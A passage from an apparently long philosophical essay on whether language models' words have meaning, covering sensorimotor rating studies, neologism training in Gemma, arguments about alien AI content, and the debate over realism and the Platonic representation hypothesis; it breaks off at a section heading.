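Suppose people rank "kick", "dance", "chair" and "justice" in that order for how much they involve the feet, and a model swaps "dance" and "chair". Those two words are each one place off, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

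These are some of the results for two of the models, including figures from an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023):

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad it seems | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

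People disagree with each other, so a correlation of 1 would be too strict a standard. Xu and colleagues instead checked whether a model's ratings differed more from a person's than two people's ratings differed from each other. They found no sign of this for GPT-4 on the seven scales that didn't ask about a sense or a movement, on four of the six sensory scales, or on two of the five movement scales. The ratings from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini did differ more on every sensory and movement scale.

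It is less clear what the ratings measure. Xu and colleagues first asked a model how much it experienced things by sensing or moving. It replied that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience them that way. A man born without a sense of smell could give "rose" a high rating for smell because he knows that other people smell roses. A model's high rating is likewise evidence that it knows about people. A low rating may only mean that people seldom write about such things, as Xu and colleagues suggest for movement.

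In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how strongly some words relate to the senses and the body, then tested it on other words. The model gained no new experience of the world, but the match between its overall arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.577, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on ratings reorganised the model's representations. It may also have taught the model how people turn what they know about the senses and the body into a number from 0 to 5.

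### Whether images help

Training on images gives a model something closer to sight. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 and PaLM most on the scales most closely related to sight. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the images may not explain its improvement. DeepSeek-V3, which handles only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini can process images, yet its correlation with people for sight was −0.08 before Wu and colleagues trained it further.

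Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, compared text-only Llama models with matching versions that were also trained on images. The versions trained on images gave ratings of how concrete words are that were closer to people's ratings, even though the test used only text. According to *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026), some comparisons with brain recordings favour models trained on images and others favour text-only models.

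Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that how much a text-only model misses also depends on how much sensory information language already carries. Language carries at least some of this information. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes earlier research in which language models arranged colour words much as people perceive the colours.

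### What comes to mind first

Models and people can be compared on what a word brings to mind as well as on how they rate it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and word associations. For each noun, they then compared the share of answers in each category with the shares from a study of people.

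No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less. When the same models rated nouns on scales such as emotion and colour, however, the best reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. The best models can therefore rate how words relate to feelings fairly well, but they are less likely than people to mention feelings unprompted.

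The human lists came from a study of German words, and the models worked from English translations, which could explain part of the gap. But Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap using a different study and another way of sorting the answers. Larger models gave better ratings, but their lists were not reliably more like people's.

### Different meanings or mistakes about flowers

On a conceptual-role theory, these results are direct evidence about meaning. The role of "flower" includes what a person says when she smells one, and a text-only model cannot use the word that way. The ratings and lists measure other parts of the role. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that people born blind can represent colours much as sighted people do. If a person born blind means red by "red", lacking a sense is not enough to change a word's content. A role theorist could still say that GPT-3.5,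 whose ratings for the feet had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, had only part of the concept of a kick.

An externalist would attribute the same mismatch to ignorance. Like Putnam's "elm", a model's "tulip" can refer to the right plant even if the model rates tulips as strongly scented. The rating is a mistake only if the word refers to tulips, since it would be right if the word referred to hyacinths. A very large mismatch could still matter on Mandelkern and Linzen's account, because a model that rated tulips as loud and edible might not count as a member of our speech community.

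### Teaching a model a new word

Ratings compare words that people and models already share. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, gave a model words that no person had ever used. They worked mainly with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, in five steps:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding, the list of numbers the network starts from when it reads the word, begins as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
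2. Collect examples in which a user asks a question and adds "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Each reply has the quality the word should stand for, such as being one sentence long.
3. Adjust the new embedding to make such replies more likely, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
4. Ask the model for synonyms of the new word, or for a description of the answers it calls for.
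5. Put the synonym or description into the request in place of the new word, and check whether the replies change in the same way.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with seven qualities, including flattery and being wrong. They scored each word or description by how far it moved the model from its ordinary replies towards the examples:

score = (result − ordinary replies) / (examples − ordinary replies)

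A score of 100% means the replies showed the quality as strongly as the examples did. The new words averaged 92%, the descriptions 83%, and the first synonym 25%.

The high score for descriptions is surprising because the training never included a description of any new word. But the more powerful Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the final descriptions, combining Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into a single instruction. One new word made Gemma use "like" more often, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have detected the repeated "likes" in Gemma's answers.

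Some of the synonyms seem to be left over from the starting word. The embedding for the "like" word started as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of them had much effect on how often Gemma said "like".

### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. One was "lack", which seemed to have little to do with the new word's meaning. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu, for example, included the instructions "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual reply length and theirs.

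"Lack" also shortened the median reply of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a description that looks odd to people but consistently affects a model in the same way as the new word.

A word can cause an effect without meaning that effect. Shouting "Fire!" in a theatre makes people leave, but "fire" does not mean "leave". Some evidence also suggests that "lack" has its usual meaning for Gemma. When Hewitt and colleagues asked about the new word for wrong answers, Gemma described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", which is the ordinary use of "lack". If "lack" meant "brief" to Gemma, it should also agree that a telegram is more "lack" than a novel. Substituting the word into one kind of request can't test whether it would.

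The short replies may have an ordinary explanation. "Lack" isn't an adjective, so anyone given this request would have to guess what it meant. A reasonable guess is an answer that lacks something, and leaving things out makes an answer shorter. Experimenters could test whether the synonym really is machine-only by giving people the same request and counting the sentences in their replies.

The models' use of "lack" is therefore weak evidence that the word means something different for them. A role theorist could say that a small part of the word's role differs in these models. An externalist could say that the word has its English meaning and that the models respond to an odd sentence in an unexpected way.

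The new word's meaning is harder to determine because the word has no history outside the experiment. Its training examples were both single sentences and terse. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, asking Gemma for a "single-sentence" answer doesn't produce the same terse tone as "lack" or the new word. The researchers wanted a word for length, but the new word may therefore have come to mean terseness, and English already has words for both. Gemma's usage can't show which meaning it learned, because the researchers let it read the new word but not write it.

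Hewitt and colleagues trained another new word on replies to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference reply. The word led Gemma to produce such replies 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. Few people could recognise these replies by reading them, but the word's definition is in plain English, so human language can express its content.

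### Contents that people can't express

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that an AI system could have contents that people lack. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining program searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and social media, and finds a crucial factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which doctors could name, or it might match no category that people have or could build from the ones they have.

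Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a bank's program that gives a customer called Lucie a credit score of 550. Nothing about the number itself makes it an assessment of her credit, and with different training the same network might have predicted people's favourite films. If the program printed "Lucie is high risk" instead, it would still take an argument to show that the output meant this, because the words could in principle stand for a different category from the human one.

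Followers of Donald Davidson might reply that we can always translate a speaker by working out what it believes and wants. Cappelen and Dever answer that we might see that some aliens were sorting objects and still find that none of our categories matched theirs. The method may also fail with a program that has no beliefs or desires.

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, finds three quite different kinds of case in their discussion:

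- **Strange categories:** the factor behind the deaths may be like "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. It applies to things that are green and observed before a certain future date, and to things that are blue and not observed before then.
- **Strange parts of sentences:** a program that draws maps by its own methods might use nothing like names or predicates.
- **No truth conditions:** a program's output might express a constraint on probabilities, for example, and be neither true nor false.

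Eklund thinks it fairly obvious that there could be languages with words like "grue", but he doesn't call them alien, because "grue" is a predicate just as "green" is. He reserves the term for differences in structure, and apparent differences in structure can be misleading. For example, a language whose sentences were strings of adjectives, such as "mortal senile wise", would look alien, but its speakers might by convention use this sentence to mean that something is mortal, senile and wise, which English can also express.

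A model's sentences could also look like English but have a different structure. Eklund considers this possibility because, on Chomsky's view, people learn language using an innate faculty for it, whereas models learn by general methods. He considers the idea speculative, since a general learner could still learn English with its usual structure. There would be less reason to expect that structure in a language AI systems developed for themselves. He believes alien languages are possible mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't.

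### Whether an AI system's words could get their meaning differently

Cappelen and Dever also claim that an AI system's words may get their meaning in a different way from human words. They think existing theories of meaning rely too heavily on accidental facts about human communication. If different theories are correct for different speakers, something must determine which theory applies to whom. To address this, they adapt a principle of Timothy Williamson's, which Eklund describes as choosing the theory that maximises the speaker's knowledge. Their version focuses on the interpreter's knowledge instead. On this version, the bank should presumably interpret "550" as a credit score if it learns most by doing so.

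But something might also have to make that principle the right one, and so on without end. Cappelen and Dever accept this endless series. Eklund is sceptical, because each level is supposed to explain why the one below it holds, and many philosophers think such a chain has to stop somewhere. He suggests that a single general theory of meaning covers both people and AI systems, with the theory for each as a special case. Similarly, one theory of flight can cover both birds and aeroplanes, and nobody needs a higher theory to decide which theory of flight applies to birds.

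Eklund also doubts that we need AI to show that theories of meaning can be too narrow. Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature formed by chance that is molecule for molecule identical to a human. Swampman seems to have thoughts but has no evolutionary history, so he is already an apparent counterexample to theories that require such a history. He is a more convincing example than a chatbot because it is easier to doubt that a chatbot has thoughts.

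Eklund's view is simpler, but even if Cappelen and Dever are right, words can get their meaning in different ways and still have the same content. Similarly, two women can both own houses, though one bought hers and the other inherited it. A teacher's "Lake Baikal" might refer to the lake because she intends to use the name as earlier speakers did, while a chatbot's might refer to the same lake because of how training shaped its use of the name.

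### How to recognise alien content

Suppose that the program in the troubled community labels some patients "K7", and the doctors want to know whether the label stands for a category they lack. They must first check whether it stands for anything. They could try the program in another town and see whether the people it labels K7 die younger than others of the same age, health and income. If so, the label tracks something, even if nobody can say what. It would also help if the program could apply the label by mistake. For example, it might label a woman K7 because of a typing error in her records, then remove the label when someone corrected the error.

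It is harder to show that human language has no equivalent. The doctors could train a new word on the K7 patients, as Hewitt and colleagues did with single-sentence answers, ask a model to describe it, and see whether the description picks out the same patients. But if it didn't, the model might have described the category badly. For example, the word that made Gemma say "like" more often scored 103% and its description scored only 32%, even though English can express the idea as "use the word 'like' often."

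The doctors could also have only incomplete evidence that the label's content is alien, because the more they learn about when the label is correct, the closer they come to saying what it means. If they could state exactly when it was correct, they would have given its truth conditions in their own language. At best, they might find that the label predicts deaths better than any combination of familiar categories, and they might learn to recognise some K7 patients from examples without being able to define the category. Something similar may have happened in chess, where Lisa Schut and others found superhuman concepts in the program AlphaZero, as Hewitt and colleagues mention.

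Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with a content we can't translate. One, which they call bridging, is to find a content of our own that is close enough, just as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows but leaves out much of it. Bridging also works if the system's content is poorer than ours. If a text-only model's "flower" lacks what people know from smelling flowers, a role theorist could treat its content as part of ours rather than as something alien.

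The other way, integration, is to adopt the system's word. The doctors could start saying "K7" themselves, deferring to the program and meaning whatever category it uses the label for. On an externalist view, they could then truly say that a patient was K7 without knowing what K7 was, and people would now be able to express the content.

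## Comparisons between models, and the dispute over realism

The doctors who start saying "K7" assume that the label stands for something about their patients, but it might only stand for a pattern in the records, such as one clerk's habits when filling in forms. The same doubt arises about a chatbot's use of "Lake Baikal", because the chatbot has learned from writing about the lake and has never been near it.

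Realism about a model is the view that its representations track a world independent of language and of any observer. Linguistic idealism is the view that nothing outside language contributes to what the model's words mean. A realist and an idealist can agree about which sentences a chatbot will print and still disagree about what would make those sentences false. If every book gave the wrong depth for Lake Baikal and the chatbot repeated it, a realist would say the chatbot was mistaken, even if nobody ever found out.

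### A model as a brain in a vat

In 1981 Putnam imagined brains floating in a vat of nutrients, wired to a computer that gives them the experience of ordinary life. As Ma, Zhang and Zhu explain in *Brain in a Vat* (2023), one of these brains might say "I am a brain in a vat", but its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to real brains and vats, because nothing connects its use of them to those objects. Putnam concluded that we are not such brains, because if we were, we could not use these words to say so.

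Ma and colleagues argue that language models are in the same position, because they learn only how words relate to other words. As an illustration, they started a conversation between two copies of GPT-4 with the remark "It is hot today." The copies recommended sunscreen and ice cream, then repeatedly thanked each other and wished each other a good day. The exchange is weak evidence that the words had no connection to the weather. Two polite strangers with nothing to discuss might also end up exchanging goodbyes, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

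When one of Putnam's brains in a vat decides to reach for a cup, the computer responds with the sight of a hand and the feel of china, whereas a language model in pre-training can't do anything that affects the text it gets next. But the model's training text has a causal connection to the world that the brains' words lack. Putnam supposed that the machinery had come about by chance, so no real tree had ever influenced what a brain called a "tree". The text about Lake Baikal came from people who had sailed on the lake or measured it, and from others who had read their reports. Putnam's argument relies on there being no such connection, so it can't simply be transferred to models. Izzy, whom Mandelkern and Linzen imagine in a sensory deprivation chamber, is a closer comparison, because he got his words from people outside.

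### The case for linguistic idealism

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) accept that people's writing affects a model but deny that this makes the model represent the world. They apply the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism, a conceptual-role theory on which a sentence's meaning depends on what speakers are entitled to infer from it and on what entitles them to say it. Brandom explains truth and reference through connections within language. For example, "That's true" gets its content from an earlier statement, much as "it" gets its content from an earlier noun.

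Arai and Tsugawa find something similar inside BERT. When BERT processes "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", its activations link "it" to "that" and "pig", without any contact with a pig. They conclude that for a model trained only on text, reference stays within language. But someone who reads the same sentence in a letter also links "it" to "pig" without seeing one. The link between "it" and "pig" doesn't show whether "that pig" connects to an animal, which is the question that matters.

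Their main argument concerns the ways in which the world could affect a text-only model:

1. The world can affect such a model only through its training text, people's ratings of its answers, and what users type.
2. People can change any of these as they like.
3. So nothing guarantees that the model represents the world.

Arai and Tsugawa think that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in a model's training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe it.

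The swap might not work as well as they expect, because the text would still contain toffee apples, paint charts and Snow White. When Slocum and colleagues' models learned false claims from invented documents, they often gave up the more obvious falsehoods when challenged. Even if the swap worked, the lack of a guarantee wouldn't show that there is no connection. A thermometer gives a false reading when someone holds a match under it, but it still measures the room's temperature the rest of the time. And if the model now has a false belief about apples, as the example suggests, its word "apples" must still refer to apples.

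Arai and Tsugawa also move between a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that text-only models are linguistically idealist in the sense that they have no perceptual experience. A realist can agree with that, because most people who talk about Lake Baikal have no perceptual experience of it either. The strong claim is that nothing outside language enters into what the models' words mean, and it requires inferentialism as well. Brandom himself doesn't draw this conclusion. He now holds that the world has a conceptual structure independent of us. Arai and Tsugawa side with Jürgen Habermas, who criticised Brandom for this, and say that models' statements are best understood as not describing the structure of the world.

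They therefore need an account of truth that doesn't rely on the world, and they propose a consensus theory. On this theory, the practice a chatbot shares with the people who talk to it and rate it makes its statements correct, and a bad rating is a penalty for breaking the rules. This describes fairly well how a chatbot learns which answers are acceptable. But a rater who penalises "Lake Superior is the deepest lake" does so because she thinks Baikal is deeper, and she would rate the answer differently if a new survey showed she was wrong. She is trying to judge the answer by the depth of the lakes, not by the opinion of other raters.

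### True beliefs inside the Matrix

A model's representations might also be true of surroundings of its own. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a computer simulation of city life. Neo, the hero, thinks that he has hair and that it is sunny outside, although his hairless body is really floating in a pod in a dark and ruined world. Most viewers conclude that he is wrong about almost everything. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that someone who has always been in such a simulation would have largely correct beliefs. His reasoning runs as follows:

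1. Suppose that computation underlies the particles that physicists describe, that beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and that our minds are also outside it but interact with it.
2. None of this would mean that there are no tables. It would tell us what tables are ultimately made of, as quantum mechanics does.
3. If we have always lived in a simulation, then this is simply how things are.
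4. So if we have always lived in a simulation, there are still tables, and most of our ordinary beliefs about them are true.

George Berkeley reached a similar conclusion in the eighteenth century by holding that appearance is reality. Chalmers finds that implausible. On his view, the simulated table is more than an appearance because a computation outside the perceiver's mind underlies it.

A natural objection is that simulating something doesn't produce the real thing, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Chalmers knows of this objection but still defends his conclusion in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), he replies to Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who both dispute his claim that objects in a simulation are real.

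Putnam and Chalmers can agree that when someone who has always lived in a simulation says "tree", the word doesn't refer to trees outside it. Chalmers adds that the word refers to something inside the simulation, so the person's statement "There is a tree in the garden" can be true.

If a language model were like Neo, its word "lake" would refer to something in its training text, perhaps a pattern in how people write about lakes, and its sentence about Baikal could be true of that pattern. There are two reasons to doubt the comparison. First, the simulation Chalmers describes can track every particle and responds to actions within it, so a person who pushes a glass off a table will see it break. The training text contradicts itself, mixes novels with surveys, and never responds to the model in pre-training. Second, a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation learns the word "lake" there, but the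 model got it from people who live among real lakes. If letters about Lake Baikal began to arrive in a simulation from outside, the inhabitants could presumably use the name to talk about the real lake.

### What images, tools and feedback change

Many chatbots now process images as well as text. Arai and Tsugawa write about text-only models but think their discussion can extend to these chatbots too, because Brandom's own version of inferentialism leaves room for perceptual experience. However, they call text-only models linguistically idealist because such models have no perceptual experience, and this reason less clearly applies to a model that processes photographs. A photograph gives a model a connection to Lake Baikal that doesn't depend on anyone's description. If a guidebook wrongly describes the shore as flat, a photograph can show the mountains there.

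But images alone wouldn't satisfy someone who worries about brains in vats, since those brains already have vivid visual experiences. People also decide what to photograph and which pictures to put online. Ma and colleagues think action is missing. They argue that a system forms better concepts of things by handling them, and that it needs to learn through trial and error as well as from stored text.

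Tools allow some of this. A chatbot that searches the web mostly gets more text, but one that controls an echo sounder on a boat can get a measurement that nobody wrote. If it predicts a depth of 1,600 metres and the sounder measures 900, it has a reason to correct its estimate. A chatbot that runs a program and gets an unexpected error is in a similar position.

Feedback matters on some theories of content because it can provide a standard for whether an internal state is correct. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain this with Davidson's Swampman, who has no history when he first appears. On Shea's theory, Swampman's internal states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns what works. A model could acquire content in the same way, through training in which it succeeds or fails at tasks. By contrast,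 an echo sounder reading given to a model in conversation usually stops influencing it when the conversation ends. Ratings in training have a lasting effect, and they depend indirectly on the world through what the raters know about it.

Images, tools and feedback matter most on theories that base content on perception or function. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, a model's word "Baikal" might refer to the lake without any of them.

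### The Platonic hypothesis

Models that learn in different ways might come to represent things alike because they are all learning about the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is happening. They found that as image models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. They suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

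*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the idea behind the hypothesis, which is that images and text are both projections of one underlying reality. A duck on a pond, for example, can leave traces in a photograph and in a diary. A model trained only on photographs and one trained only on diaries could then both learn that ducks and ponds tend to occur together.

This argument for realism is attractive because it doesn't require tracing how a particular word got its reference. But it depends on the models agreeing, which is harder to measure than it seems.

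### Comparing two models on five pictures

Researchers can't compare the activations of two models directly. One model may use 768 numbers for each item and the other 4,096, and the tenth number need not play the same role in both. Instead, researchers compare how the models arrange the same items. Similarity between these arrangements is called representational alignment.

A common measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. Suppose that we have five captioned pictures, of a lake, a river, a duck, a dog and a cat. We give the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each item, we then list the two others whose activations are closest to it in each model. In this invented example, the image model places the duck near water, where people usually photograph ducks, and the language model places it with the other animals:

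| Item | Two nearest in the image model | Two nearest in the language model | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | River, duck | River, dog | 1 of 2 |
| River | Lake, duck | Lake, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Duck | River, lake | Dog, cat | 0 of 2 |
| Dog | Cat, duck | Duck, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | Dog, duck | Duck, dog | 2 of 2 |

The overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. With *n* items and *k* neighbours for each:

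overlap = (1 / n) × Σ (shared neighbours of each item / k)

Here the average overlap is (½ + ½ + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from two unrelated models. The overlap expected by chance is k / (n − 1), which is 2/4 here because each item has only four possible neighbours. Real studies use many more items. In one of the main tests, with 1,024 captioned pictures and ten neighbours for each, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

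Nearest-neighbour overlap measures whether two models place the same items closest together, but ignores how far apart the items are. The best-known measure that takes account of the whole arrangement is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each model makes every pair of items. It is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match perfectly.

### How much of the agreement is chance

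Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher scores without agreeing any better.

One reason is width, the number of activations a model uses for each item. If the activations are random and there are enough of them, every item ends up about equally different from every other, so two such models will look alike on CKA even if they are unrelated. This chance agreement grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of items. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem because its chance level doesn't depend on width.

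The other reason is that deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models should match, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. Even if the scores are due only to chance, the best of 1,600 will tend to be higher than the best of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues calibrate the scores:

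1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer go with the right pictures, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and set a threshold that only about 5% of the results exceed.
4. Calculate (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or record zero if the score is below the threshold.

If the best score were 0.44 and the threshold 0.30, for example, the calibrated score would be 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.2.

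They applied this to 204 pairings of an image model with a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They found no alignment in the distances between close neighbours after calibration. So as the language models became more capable, their representations matched those of the image models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours were. Comparing language models with models trained on video gave a similar result when the video models were large enough.

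Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbours. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. It is a weaker claim, because models that agree on neighbours can still disagree on distances.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) that Huh and colleagues had already reported only a "very weak trend" with CKA. The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis therefore came mainly from nearest-neighbour comparisons from the start.

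### Whether the correction removes too much

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that chance explains why wider models score higher on CKA. The activations of real models are far from random, and they found no sign that greater width made items more uniformly unlike each other. They propose instead that models represent an item by combining its attributes, such as having wings or living on water. On their account, a wider model has more room to keep these attributes separate, so the attributes interfere with each other less and the models really do become more alike.

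*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between neighbour lists and CKA mixes two differences. Neighbour lists cover small groups of items and ignore distances, while CKA covers the whole set and takes distances into account. To separate the two, the paper uses a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. It joins all the items using the smallest possible total length of links, then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, agreement on links still increased with capability. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement fell and the trend became flatter, and the same happened with neighbours. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are related, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on distances.

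In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) think that this result adds less than it seems to. The cheapest road network always includes the road from each village to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, about 88% of the links that two models shared were links between nearest neighbours, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

Shi and colleagues also challenge the calibration itself. They argue that it can remove a real trend toward convergence because it corrects the best score from all the layers. Suppose a small model's best raw score is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the large model seems to agree less. This would be right if the chance agreement in the threshold were also present in the raw score. But the large model's best match might come from a middle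 layer where chance agreement is low, while its high threshold comes from another layer. The correction would then subtract agreement that wasn't due to chance.

In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of individual models, without looking at how well the models matched each other. When they compared fixed layers instead, in the middle or at the end of the network, calibrated CKA still increased with language model size. They conclude that it is an open question whether models converge on the whole arrangement. Their paper is from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

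Shi and colleagues describe a study by Koepke and others, *Back into Plato's Cave*, in which neighbour overlap collapsed when the researchers tested many more items but kept the number of neighbours the same. Koepke and the others concluded that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the comparison becoming finer as items are added. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a duck may be various waterbirds, but among a million they may all be mallards facing left. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed roughly stable. Under either explanation, image models and language models could both group ducks with other waterbirds but differ in which mallards they place closest together.

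Whether two models match can also depend on which items are tested. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that two models can arrange one set of inputs alike and another set differently. A match on holiday photographs might disappear on X-rays. The paper adds that we can't say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until we decide which differences between two arrangements to ignore. If we ignore too many, the hypothesis can become trivial. For example, some measures treat two arrangements as the same whenever stretching and skewing can turn one into the other, and when there are fewer items than activations, these measures can count almost any two models as a perfect match. But if we require the distances to be exactly equal, models of different designs will almost never match.

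The evidence therefore supports the view that models are becoming more similar in which items they represent as neighbours, at least for the kinds of pictures and captions that researchers have used. Researchers still dispute whether the distances between items are also becoming more similar across models.

### From agreement to realism

Agreement about neighbours supports realism only with a further argument, which we can set out like this:

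1. Image models and language models learn from different data, and they increasingly arrange things alike as they improve.
2. The best explanation is that both are recovering the structure of the world that produced their data.
3. So their representations are about that world.

Landau and Keren object that similar structure does not determine content, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The invented image model's state for the duck might represent ducks, photographs of ducks, or a certain arrangement of colours. Its neighbours would be the same in each case, so the overlap with the language model would still be 0.6. This is Fodor's disjunction problem applied to a whole arrangement of states instead of a single one, and Putnam's permutation argument raises a related difficulty about the reference of words.

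Landau and Keren find the Platonic hypothesis more defensible as the modest claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. This claim leaves open what generates them. But Huh and colleagues also connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. Landau and Keren think that to support this stronger claim, researchers would have to identify the states that carry content, find out how later parts of the model use them, and show how they contribute to success or failure at a task.

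They see Gröger and colleagues' results as a practical example of their objection, since agreement that looked meaningful turned out to be partly chance. But the two problems are different. Calibration can show that two models agree more than chance would predict. Even with perfect calibration, we still wouldn't know whether the duck state was about ducks or photographs.

Despite Landau and Keren's objection, a realist who already thinks, for other reasons, that "duck" in the language model's captions refers to ducks can take the agreement as evidence that the model has learned something true about them. On that view, the caption and the photograph are about the same bird, and the language model, trained only on text, groups that bird with the birds that look most like it. That would be hard to explain if text contained no information about what birds are like.

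### The rival explanation from shared data

The argument for realism also assumes that the models learn from sufficiently different data. Much of the text and many of the pictures come from the same internet, and people with the same interests produced both. Gröger and colleagues mention earlier work that attributes convergence partly to shared training data. CLIP, which they tested, learns by matching pictures with captions, so its agreement with a language model could come directly from the captions. They also tested DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions, so its agreement with a language model is better evidence for realism.

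But people chose the pictures. They photograph ducks on ponds and also write about ducks on ponds. If nobody was interested in ducks at sea, both kinds of model could learn that ducks belong on ponds. The models would then agree because of what people find worth recording, and they might agree in the same way even if many more ducks lived at sea.

Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text embedding models, which turn pieces of text into lists of numbers for tasks such as searching, and found that the two kinds agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times as common would have about a tenth of the disagreement. Statisticians expect this pattern when people estimate the same quantity from more and more measurements, and Bangachev and colleagues interpret the disagreement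 as noise from a lack of data. But the pattern doesn't show what the models are estimating. With more text, two models could be getting closer to the truth about ducks or to the way people write about ducks. Both kinds of model learned from text, so both would learn the same popular mistakes.

Researchers could use Arai and Tsugawa's apples to tell these explanations apart. They could train two language models on text in which apples are consistently rainbow-coloured, and compare both with an image model trained on ordinary photographs. If the language models learned the false colour, they would agree with each other about apples and disagree with the image model. Agreement between language models would then be a poorer guide to the colour of apples than agreement between a language model and an image model, which would disappear when the text was wrong.

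Researchers could test the influence of people's choices by training a vision model on pictures that nobody chose, such as those from cameras that take a photograph every hour wherever they happen to be. If this model agreed with language models as well as DINOv2 does, people's taste in photographs couldn't explain the agreement on the image side.

Shared data and a shared world overlap as explanations of why models agree, though. People photograph ducks on ponds partly because that is where ducks live. A realist can accept that models learn about the world through what people record, as long as the records depend on what the world is like. The shared-data explanation threatens realism only to the extent that the models would have agreed in the same way if the world had been different.

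### What an idealist can accept

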